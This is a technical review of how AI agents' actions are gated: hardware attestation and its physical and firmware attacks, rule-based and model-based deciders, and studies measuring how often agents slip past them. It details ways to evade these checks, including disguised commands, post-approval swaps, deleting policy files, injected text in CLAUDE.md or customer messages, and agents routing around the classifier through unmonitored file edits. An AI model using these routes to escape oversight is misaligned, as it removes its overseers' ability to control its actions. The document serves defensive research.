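Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access from altering or replaying data, and that it wouldn't register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It added that some newer processors have an optional integrity mode that gives more protection against devices like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out a fix, as did its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the Battering RAM researchers and almost certainly concerns that attack. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't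 change the encryption in existing processors, so these weaknesses will remain for the life of the machines.

Software attacks get a different response. In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), AMD acknowledges the Fabricked flaw and lists the minimum firmware version that an attestation report should show, so a verifier can reject unpatched machines. AMD has also occasionally repaired physical weaknesses. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it offers updates for one such attack on its security processor but maintains that the attack falls outside the threat model.

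Repairs haven't ended the software attacks. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* describes a later attack, Mior, in which researchers who controlled the hypervisor and start-up firmware could again change an AMD virtual machine's memory and fake its signed report. A companion attack, *SKYFALL*, only reads data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) concerns another way for a malicious host to infer data from a protected virtual machine, which Intel says careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent. Attacks that only read data still threaten a component that needs integrity more than secrecy, because an intruder who reads the key that signs the shop's verdicts can sign "allow" from any computer.

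### Whether the machine's owner is trusted

Interposer attacks hardly matter if the shop owns its server, keeps it in a locked room and trusts the people with the key. Its adversaries are then customers, remote intruders and its own agent, who can't fit a circuit board under a memory module. Measured boot and credential release still help against them, because replacing the decision component over the network changes its measurement.

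Fabricked and Mior matter more here because an intruder who starts with a stolen password, or an agent that escapes from its own virtual machine, might eventually gain control of the hypervisor and the firmware. The trusted execution environment is designed for that case, but it would fail on a server without the repairs. The shop should therefore install firmware updates promptly and have its verifier reject reports that show an old version.

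A rented server is an intermediate case. The cloud provider has physical control, and one dishonest technician might need only a few minutes alone with the machine to attack it. But large providers guard their buildings and have a lot to lose, and the technician would have to find the right server among thousands. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. For the shop, attestation therefore protects well against the provider's other customers and intruders in its software, but considerably less well against the provider itself.

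Attestation is weakest when the machine's owner is the adversary and outsiders rely on the reports. Suppose the shop promises customers that a published policy decides every refund, runs the decision component on its own server, and offers attestation reports as evidence. It secretly runs a different program that refuses valid claims. Each refused claim on a pair of headphones saves $140, so two would pay for DDRop's device and eight would pay for TEE.fail's. The shop would also need someone skilled enough to use the equipment, but the researchers have published DDRop's design and code. A report from a machine in the owner's hands is therefore poor evidence that the published policy is in use when the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

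Some systems depend on this kind of report. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars' worth each month. Its operators run the machines themselves, and its users rely on attestation because they don't trust the operators. Since the attack, several such networks have begun to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only particular, approved processors. Intel similarly tells anyone relying on attestation to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and notes that the platform's owner can use certificates to show which machines the owner controls.

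In Proof-of-Guardrail, the dishonest developer rents a machine from AWS and has no physical access to the hardware. AWS signs the reports with its own key, so a key stolen from an Intel processor wouldn't let the developer forge one. Users must still trust AWS, which could sign a false report. If the developer moved the same wrapper to an Intel server in its own office, users would get the same kind of report but much less assurance. Anyone who relies on attestation to guard against a dishonest owner therefore needs to know who physically controls the machine, which the report usually doesn't show.

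### What changes after loading

Even perfect hardware measures a program only at a particular moment. Suppose the decision component starts on Monday. On Tuesday, a malformed proposal exploits a flaw in the code that reads amounts, and from then on the program in memory allows every refund. On Wednesday, the gateway requests a new attestation. The random number is fresh, the signature is valid and the measurement is still the one from Monday, so every check passes. The key service then releases the signing key to the corrupted program, if the program didn't already have it.

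AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes how a malicious hypervisor could alter a processor setting from outside a protected virtual machine and corrupt part of the memory of a program running inside it. This could happen even if the program's code had no flaws and its measurement was correct. AMD has released fixes.

Programs also load things after the measurement. Proof-of-Guardrail loads the agent at that point and leaves it unmeasured by design. The shop's policy is also loaded later, and an attested rule evaluator given a $20,000 limit is no better than a corrupted one. The shop could include the policy in the measured software, as Proof-of-Guardrail does with the guardrail's settings, but each new version would then change the measurement. It is more practical for the decision component to put the current policy's hash in the part of the attestation report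 reserved for its own data, so that the verifier can check the program and the policy separately.

Researchers have long tried to attest more than the code that loaded. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) traces several of these attempts, including work by Kil and colleagues, who argued that attestation has to cover properties that change while a program runs. The paper's own system, AEGIS, is designed for agents on large shared computing clusters. It attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job that somebody authorized, and it looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. This could reveal a properly measured agent that starts behaving badly. But the program that observes the actions still has to be sound, and measuring that program shows only how it started.

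Simpler measures shorten the period in which a corrupted program can do damage. If the shop restarts the decision component every night from a read-only copy, changes held only in memory disappear, and any change to the copy on disk shows up in the new measurement. If the signing key also expires each night, the program must pass a new attestation before it can sign anything the next day. The restart doesn't fix the flaw in the code that reads amounts, so the intruder can send the same malformed proposal again in the morning.

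## Controlled tests of rule-based deciders

Signatures and hardware measurements can show that the installed decision component is the one running, but not how many forbidden actions it lets through. Researchers can measure this by submitting actions whose correct verdicts they already know and counting the mistakes. Jing (2026) did this in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer, where a wrong verdict can lead to a deleted file.

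### Four roles and 313 cases

Jing divides the handling of an action among four roles. A planner proposes the action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor rechecks the approval before running it, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is a rule-based decider with 17 rules. It accepts either ordinary command text or structured requests that name an operation from a fixed list and the files it affects. With structured requests, the gate doesn't have to interpret the command language.

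The benchmark has 313 cases in five groups:

- 54 normal tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous actions, such as deleting a protected file;
- 122 disguised commands, which express a forbidden action in a form the rules may not recognize;
- 31 attempts to change an action after its approval or to misuse an approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy or a log that the gate can't write to.

Jing recorded the correct verdict for every case and froze the set before testing any version of the system. Of the eight configurations tested, these five show the main results:

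| Configuration | Disguised commands that succeeded | Openly dangerous actions allowed | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full architecture, plus a check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

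The rates for disguised commands leave out five that Windows would have rejected anyway, so 7.7% is 9 of 117. Jing counts "ask a person" as permission because an agent working alone might approve its own request. The 23.0% may therefore include actions an employee would have refused.

The sandbox limits which files a program can change, however the command is written. It stopped 27 disguised commands that the rest of the system had let through. Jing therefore attributes much of the final protection to the operating system, and warns that crediting the gate would overstate its role.

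Checking the file's bytes raised the number of post-approval attacks blocked from 19 to 28 of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%). The check guards against changes made after approval, so it made no difference to disguised commands.

The gate refused none of the 54 normal tasks. The sandbox, which allowed writing in fewer folders than the gate did, refused six (11.1%). The initial count was 11, but five of those tasks only read files, and Jing's model of the sandbox had wrongly treated them as writing. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

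When Jing deliberately introduced 32 faults, the system failed closed in 28 cases (87.5%). The other four would matter a great deal to a shop, because an attacker needs only one kind of fault that lets payments through.

### Four defects that design review missed

Jing found four defects in the implementation, all by running tests and none by reviewing the design.

An undefined variable made two kinds of structured request crash every time. The program treated each crash as a denial, so the system looked stricter even though part of it had stopped working. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have scored this as an improvement.

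The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of records with two processes, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, but none with one. Making each process wait its turn eliminated the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A shop running 40 copies of its agent could easily have hit this fault, and an auditor comparing the log with the bank statement might have mistaken the missing entries for signs of a break-in.

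The remaining two defects concerned approvals. One was the missing check of the file's bytes. In a test that executed the commands, two of seven attempts to swap an approved file deleted a decoy file that Jing had placed, and after the repair none did. The other defect let an agent reuse an approval. The system blocked only 77.8% of reuse attempts until Jing made each approval valid for a single use.

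A reviewer reading the design would have had little reason to object, because it included an approval step, a log and a rule to deny on error. The defects were in how the code used them. Finding four defects also gives little indication of how many remain.

Zhou (2026) reports a similar experience in *CATP* with a program that checks the tool calls of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. CATP logs each decision and can later issue a signed receipt that repeats details from the log, such as the verdict and the tool's name. The program that verified receipts didn't compare all of these details with the log, so it accepted five validly signed receipts that contradicted it. For example, a receipt could give the verdict as "deny" when the log recorded "allow". The verifier gave the expected answer in 8 of 13 cases, and in all 13 after Zhou added the missing comparisons. Zhou signed these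 receipts with a working key, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could forge one.

Some faults appear only after a system has run for a while. Jing first measured decision times of 4 to 6 milliseconds, but with an empty log. Once the log had 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds, and finding the oldest record took 676. The shop's log would reach that size in less than two weeks if each of its 1,000 daily refunds added four lines. A better search cut the time for a recent approval to under 1 millisecond and the time for the oldest record to 228. Jing notes that an attacker could still slow the gate down by making it look up very old records.

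### Asking the model to check itself

Jing also tested the simpler alternative of telling a model to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Three models each judged 150 of the cases five times, with no gate or sandbox.

| System | Disguised commands let through | Normal tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, instructions only | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, instructions only | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
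| GPT-6 Astra, instructions only | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| Full architecture with byte check and sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

The models allowed the action in 78.1% of all individual answers about openly dangerous actions. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they would with an employee present, because "ask a person" again counts as permission even though the instructions told the models to ask. GPT-6 Astra asked in 32.7% of all its answers and never refused outright. The figures therefore show that such instructions protect poorly when nobody is there to answer, but they are less informative about a shop whose staff handle requests promptly. The comparison with the gate is also rough because the models judged a smaller sample.

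A rule-based gate returns the same verdict for the same action and policy, whichever model proposed the action. It also has no model fees, whereas the three models cost $0.22 per decision on average.

### Whether the gate was out of reach

Jing assumes that the agent can't change the gate, its policy or its log, because the sandbox keeps it out of the folders where they are stored. The study's results cast some doubt on this assumption.

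The 7.7% figure comes partly from a program that predicted what the sandbox would do. To check the predictions, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands through the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had a real effect. The close match is misleading because the program had also predicted five successes among the 94 commands, but none of those were the five that succeeded.

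Three of the five successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox permits changes. A fourth was hard to interpret because of files the agent had created itself. The fifth deleted a decoy file outside the workspace. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace, but blocked deletion only on the same disk volume as the workspace. Jing ran the commands on a relocated copy of the system because running them on the live one could have destroyed the gate under test.

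A later comparison with the sandbox switched off went wrong in this way when two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. An automatic check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file and repeated the test with stricter exclusions.

The effect of deleting a policy file depends on the design. CATP blocks every action if its policy file is damaged, but if the file is missing, it treats the check as switched off and allows the action. Zhou lists this as expected behaviour, and it is convenient for someone who has installed the program but not yet written any rules. However, an agent that could delete the file would gain more than one that could only corrupt it. It would be safer to record, where the agent cannot alter it, that a policy must exist.

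Jing's study has other limits. One independent researcher built the system, wrote the attacks and tested everything on a single Windows machine. The study excludes supply-chain attacks and cases where several agents work together. It gives fairly good evidence of how well an intact gate judges one agent's commands and how reliably the executor follows the gate's decisions. It doesn't measure resistance to tampering, because its threat model excludes tampering.

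### Forged evidence and downgraded policies

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran a much larger test of VeriWeave Govern. They generated 60,000 artificial cases from five fields, including health care and financial services, and labelled each with the correct verdict. Some cases contain attacks of seven kinds:

- outdated evidence;
- false details about a document's signature;
- official-sounding text in an unreliable document;
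- large amounts of weak evidence;
- evidence that contradicts other evidence;
- a request to use an older version of the policy;
- a different tool that has the same risky effect.

None of the attacks got VeriWeave to allow an action that it should have refused or sent to a person. Ordinary access control based on the requester's role failed against 71.4% of the attacks, and access control based on attributes of the request failed against 85.7%. The comparison is weak because neither alternative has rules about evidence or human review, while the answer key follows the same principles as VeriWeave. The result therefore mostly shows that VeriWeave applies its own rules correctly.

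The tests that removed one control at a time are more informative. Without the evidence requirement, 57.2% of attacks succeeded, so the attacks could do harm. Removing the control that ties each decision to the policy version in force at the time made VeriWeave wrongly allow 6.7% of all cases, but still no attacks succeeded. That is odd, because checking versions and dates is the intended defence against a downgraded policy. Another control may have caught those attacks, or the cases may not have depended on the version. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues don't give separate results for each kind of attack, so the test is poor evidence that the version check works.

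The forged-signature tests have a similar limitation. VeriWeave uses the signature as one of several features in a document's trust score, and these tests supply false information about the signature. They don't involve stolen keys or a corrupted signature-checking program.

In a separate test, two people judged 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules and agreed on every one. VeriWeave never allowed an action that they would have refused or sent for review, but of the 80 actions they would have allowed, it sent 30 to a person. Open Policy Agent and Cedar, given equivalent policies, got the same scores. At that rate, the shop's employees would have to review more than a third of the refunds that could safely go through automatically.

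Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, like Jing, exclude compromise of the server, the signing keys and the policy store. An attacker in their tests can ask for an old policy but can't replace the current one. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, explains why this exclusion matters: "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". Its threat model also assumes that the model writing the policies is uncompromised.

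### Experiments that tamper

Several experiments interfere with protected parts of a system. Zhou ran 29 short scenarios in which CATP blocked actions when the policy was invalid or the log couldn't be written to. CATP also detected altered log entries and a different policy given to an auditor after the decision. This last check would not detect a policy swapped before the decision, because the record would then correctly identify the intruder's policy. Tallam deleted log records at random, and the Proof-of-Guardrail team altered a guardrail's code to test whether attestation revealed the change. *When Answering Is Administering* reports changing the policies of deployed coding agents through replies to their permission requests.

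Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) came closest to attacking the decider itself in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They studied SAGA, a system whose central service, the Provider, decides which agents may contact one another. They replaced parts of the Provider with malicious versions and carried out 16 attacks. Seven came from the part that manages requests, seven from the database and two from the access-control engine, which makes the decisions. The engine permitted contact that the policy forbade in one of these two attacks, and refused contact that the policy permitted in the other. The rest of the Provider accepted both decisions because it could not distinguish false decisions from real ones.

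They then tested two ways of detecting a corrupted Provider. In auditing, ordinary-looking users send requests whose correct answers they know. If the Provider mishandles each request with probability α, and auditors make *m* checks every δ seconds, each of which always notices a mishandled request, the expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − α)^*m*).

In the experiment, δ was 15 seconds, α was 0.3 and three of the checks could reveal the attacks, which gives an average detection time of about 23 seconds. If the Provider mishandled only one request in a hundred, the same auditing would take over eight minutes on average to detect it.

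The formula assumes that the attacker treats auditors like everyone else. A decision component altered to allow every refund to one friend's account would always answer the shop's test requests correctly. Monitoring handles that case better. A separate program compares every request and response with the database to check whether the policy allowed the contact. In the experiment it detected every attack after a brief delay, but it relies on a complete record of the traffic and an accurate view of the database.

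Detection comes after the harm, so Laws and colleagues also considered copying the service onto several machines that must agree on each operation. Tolerating one malicious copy takes four machines. With this arrangement, the system handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as the original did, compared with roughly 95% with monitoring and 85% with auditing. The researchers copied only the database for these measurements, so the results don't include the overhead of running several deciders.

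Unlike the shop's decider, SAGA decides whether agents may contact each other, not whether they may make tool calls such as refunds. More importantly, the decider in the experiment was already malicious when the test began, so the results show how quickly defenders might notice, not how hard it is to take the decider over. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how often agents succeed in corrupting a tool-call decider under different protections.

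### What a tampering experiment would vary and measure

For the refund gate, such an experiment could vary five things:

| What to vary | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Where the decision component runs | In the agent's own process; separately under the same user account; under another account; on another machine |
| What the attacker can already do | Submit refund forms; run commands as the agent; write to the policy store; control the operating system |
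| What the attacker tries to change | The program; the policy; prices and refund totals; keys; the clock; the log |
| Which protection is on | None; signed policies; signed policies with a minimum version; an outside copy of the log's head; attestation |
| Who attacks | A fixed script; an agent whose ordinary task a refusal has blocked; an agent told to tamper |

The component's location probably matters most for an agent that can run code. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine as a library inside the agent's process. The agent and the engine share memory, and nothing guarantees that the agent can't bypass the engine. An experiment could show how much each additional degree of separation between them improves safety.

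A script makes the conditions easy to compare, while an agent may find routes the researchers didn't think of. An agent with a blocked task is worth testing separately, because this measures how often agents tamper without being asked.

The main result should cover both whether the attacker made an unauthorized change and whether a forbidden refund then went through. An attacker might replace the policy file, for example, but get no refund because the new file fails its signature check. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, offers a useful method. Its twelve tests record how far each attempt gets, from receiving permission to taking effect, so researchers can see which protection stopped it. One test deliberately used an overly permissive policy, and the harmful action took effect with valid permission. A tampering experiment needs a similar control so that researchers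 don't blame an intruder for harm caused by a bad policy.

They should also measure how long the shop takes to notice a change, how much money it loses in the meantime and how long it takes to restore a sound component. The test also has to include normal refunds and genuine policy updates, because otherwise a component that refuses everything would get a perfect score, as Jing's crashing requests nearly did.

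Because agents behave differently from run to run, each condition needs many attempts. If an attacker fails in all *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Twenty failures rule out only rates above about 14%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. The settings in the table make 1,440 combinations, which would require 432,000 runs at 300 each. Researchers would have to choose the combinations in which a protection could plausibly make a difference, then switch that protection on and off while keeping everything else the same.

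The deleted file in Jing's study is a reason to run these tests on disposable machines and store the original program, policy and order data elsewhere. The program that scores the attempts also has to run where the attacker can't reach it, because an attacker who controlled it could record a success as a failure.

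## When a model makes the decision or writes the policy

Jing's rules missed some disguised commands because nobody can list in advance every way of writing a forbidden action. Other decisions depend on what a message means. Suppose the shop refunds headphones that arrived broken, and a customer writes that theirs stopped working after the dog chewed the cable. A rule can compare an amount with a limit, but it usually takes a language model to recognize that the customer is describing later damage. Some designers therefore use a model decider, a decision component that is a machine-learning model. Others keep a rule-based decider and have a model write its rules.

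Coding agents raise the same difficulty, because a command can be right for one request and wrong for another. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes colleagues' copies on a shared server, it has probably gone further than the user meant. A fixed rule that permits deletion would allow this, and a rule that forbids it would block the agent even when the user did want the shared copies deleted.

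### Why intact weights don't settle the verdict

A rule-based decider computes its verdict as *v* = *f*(*P*, *x*), where *P* is the policy and *x* is the few fields the policy mentions, such as the amount and the price. Once the shop has verified the program *f* and the policy, the verdict can change only if those fields change.

When a model is the decider, the verdict is *v* = *M*(*w*, *I*, *t*), where *w* is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), *I* is its instructions, and *t* is all the text it reads about the case. One persuasive sentence in *t* can change the verdict even when the weights match their recorded hash and the instructions carry a valid signature. This is deception, since nobody has altered the component, but while a false price gives a rule one wrong number, text can change how the model applies the whole policy.

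Models can also give different answers to the same case, as they did in Jing's tests, so a mismatch on replay is much weaker evidence of corruption.

| What the shop must protect | What could go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An altered copy approves every refund to one account | A recorded hash, or trust in the supplier if the supplier runs the model |
| Instructions | Someone deletes the line that tells the model to doubt claims of prior approval | Signatures and version numbers, as for any policy |
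| Training data | Planted examples teach the model to approve requests with a certain phrase | Control over where the data comes from; a hash of the finished weights will match anyway |
| Software version | The supplier switches to a model that makes different mistakes | A fixed version, and new tests before each change |
| Material the model reads | False or persuasive text sways the verdict | Withholding whatever the decision doesn't need |

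### What Claude Code's decider reads

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of "auto mode", a widely used feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a model decides what the agent may do. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates its launch to 24 March 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that it was the default on several paid plans, and according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the default on every plan.

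According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many actions never reach the model. Read-only tool calls and edits to files in the project folder run immediately. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which at launch was the company's Sonnet 4.6 model. Its first stage is fast, gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reviews the same material at greater length and may allow the action.

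The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that it created the files it is trying to delete. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, such as web pages and file contents, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

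Withholding the agent's explanations and tool results can deprive the classifier of evidence it needs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it gave the fewest wrong approvals but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

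After Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Each added fact needs protection too, since a false report that a repository is private could get a leak approved.

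Anthropic's configuration guide says that the classifier ignores auto-mode settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. However, the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that is often in the same folder, so anyone who can edit that file can add text that the classifier will read.

All this depends on the user's words being trustworthy. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, tested auto mode by having the agent propose chosen tool calls. When the researchers put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. That is reasonable for a programmer working on their own code. In the shop, though, the customer writes the user's message, so copying this design would give the most weight to text from the person who wants the money. The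 shop can't withhold that message from the model, because the model has to judge it. But the shop could at least tell the model to treat the shop's policy as the only source of authority and the message as a claim to assess.

Delegation creates a similar problem. When one Claude Code agent starts another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the classifier monitoring the second agent would treat every delegated task as authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent issues it.

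### How often model deciders are wrong

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review. The agent works in a sandbox, and a second model judges the agent's requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the feature's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the second model approved 713 of the other 720.

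Most published error rates come from the systems' own developers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the first independent evaluation of auto mode. In the table, a wrong approval is a dangerous action that the system allowed, and a wrong refusal is an acceptable action that it blocked.

| System and test | Source | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
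|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | 17% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, 253 actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | 31.9%, among actions the classifier judged |
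| Auto-review, invented actions beyond the user's request | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Auto-review, invented prompt injections | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.7% | Not measured |
| Auto-review, requests that users had approved | Trębacz and colleagues | Not measured | 0.9% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The first stage alone wrongly approved only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage made the system tolerable to use by blocking fewer ordinary actions, but it also let more dangerous ones through.

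Ji and colleagues point out that the 81% is compatible with Anthropic's figure because they chose tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. Edits to project files made up 36.8% of the actions, and the classifier never received them. Agents turned to these edits when the usual command wasn't available, a bypass in the sense used for the refund gate. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it still wrongly approved 70.3% of the dangerous ones. The test dates from April, before Anthropic's later changes.

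People may be worse than a model at catching dangerous actions. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. Still, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests in practice, and the rate at which testers stopped the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. The comparison supports using auto mode over approving requests inattentively, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

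The same announcement also reports an outside firm's prompt-injection test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. The models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models with permission checks switched off.

People and automated tools testing Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing these cases but don't expect such a system ever to give deterministic guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

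### Sapien: a policy written from the request alone

If a model writes a policy before the task begins and ordinary code enforces it, hostile text that appears later can't change the rules. *Sapien* depends on policy integrity, the condition that the policy reflects what the user intended. To protect this condition, it shows the model that writes the policy only the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. AC4A, a permission system that *Ajar* tested, restricts its policy writer to the same kinds of material.

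Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to refund everyone on this week's recall list. Sapien's policy writer hasn't seen the list, but it can require the agent to read the list first and then refund only orders that appear on it, each for no more than the recorded price. Ordinary code then compares each proposed refund with the list. The list is untrusted data, and a false entry could still lead to an improper refund. But text hidden in the list can't add permission to send emails or raise the price limit, because the policy is fixed before the agent reads the list.

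Two inputs weaken this isolation. The first is a document that the user asks the agent to follow, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien leaves a gap in the policy for such requests and has the model fill it after the agent fetches the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy. The second is the tool documentation, which Sapien assumes is accurate. A malicious supplier's description of a tool would go straight to the policy writer.

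Claude Code has a setup command that reads the project's introductory files and the addresses in recent commands, then drafts a list of outside systems for the classifier to trust. In a downloaded project, strangers may have written the introductory files. The user accepts or rejects the draft as a whole, so the protection depends mainly on how carefully they read it.

Sapien's security test is stricter than most. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, then checks whether the policy permits any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The baseline was a simple list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each task. Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks that involve many applications.

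| Measure | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks ruled out, of 949 | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon attacks ruled out, of 212 | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time for a Toolathlon task | 548 seconds | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as they did with no policy. Across four models, they finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. On Toolathlon, where the figures come from one model, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Writing the policy took between 43 and 100 seconds across the four models, a delay that is harder to accept on short tasks.

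These percentages measure how tightly the policies restricted the agent, not how hard the policies are to corrupt, because the test assumes that the model writes the initial policy faithfully. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of content, such as false statements in an email the agent was allowed to send.

A policy writer can also grant too few permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared models that choose permissions for each task. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but the unnecessary permissions it granted left more risk.

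### AgentGuardian: a policy learned from behaviour

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy from what an agent does during a trial period. The system records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. It groups similar inputs, turns each group into a text pattern, and uses a language model to merge the patterns. It also learns ranges for measurements such as processing time and hour of the day. After the trial, the agent may follow only sequences that occurred in it, with inputs that fit the patterns.

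In tests on a research assistant and an IT support agent, AgentGuardian learned from 60 ordinary requests for each agent. It stopped 18 of 20 improper requests and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 proper ones. With only 20 improper requests, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 32%. Some of the improper requests were easy to spot, such as one with a malformed email address.

The method relies on nothing misleading happening during the trial. AgentGuardian permits one tool to follow another if it did so in at least one recorded run, so a single planted run that exports customer records and then sends an email could make AgentGuardian allow that sequence. The learned ranges also extend to the most extreme value observed. If the shop learned its refund limit this way, one improper refund of $2,000 during the trial would raise the limit to $2,000 for everyone. Abaev and colleagues suggest discarding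 rare inputs or having staff review them, but an attacker who can send many requests during the trial can make an input common.

AgentGuardian didn't test deliberate corruption, but it found that when a weaker model ran the agents, the model's planning mistakes entered the records and produced worse policies. Hostile behaviour during AgentGuardian's trial becomes part of the policy for every later task, whereas hostile text that reaches Sapien's agent can normally affect only the task in progress.

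A policy learned from clean records can still allow too much. The paper describes one learned pattern for reading files as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, but the pattern as printed has a third alternative that matches any text file whose path contains no spaces. Somebody therefore has to read a learned policy, or test it with actions it should block, before relying on it.

### Fixed limits around a model's judgement

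A hybrid uses the model for judgements that rules can't make, within limits that the model can't change. The fixed rules serve as Wu and colleagues' root policy. An action needs approval from both the rules and the model, so a misled model still can't allow anything the rules forbid. Sapien uses models this way when a policy depends on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. A fooled model can then approve a bad summary, but it can't change the recipient. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar division, with fixed rules for explicit prohibitions and a model for ambiguous cases, but doesn't evaluate it.

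Claude Code applies an administrator's list of forbidden actions before the classifier sees anything, so the classifier cannot approve an action on that list. Claude Code's "hard deny" rules are less firm because they are sentences that the classifier reads. No user request is supposed to override them, but the classifier still has to recognize that a rule applies. In Codex, the sandbox sets the fixed limit, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* confirms that the sandbox's restrictions stay the same when a model takes over the reviewing. But the reviewer's job is to grant exceptions to those restrictions, so a misled reviewer can let an action run outside the sandbox.

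Fixed rules also have to recognize an action to control it. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring a person's approval before the agent publishes code won't match the same command written with extra options. Limits on a structured field, such as a refund amount, avoid this problem.

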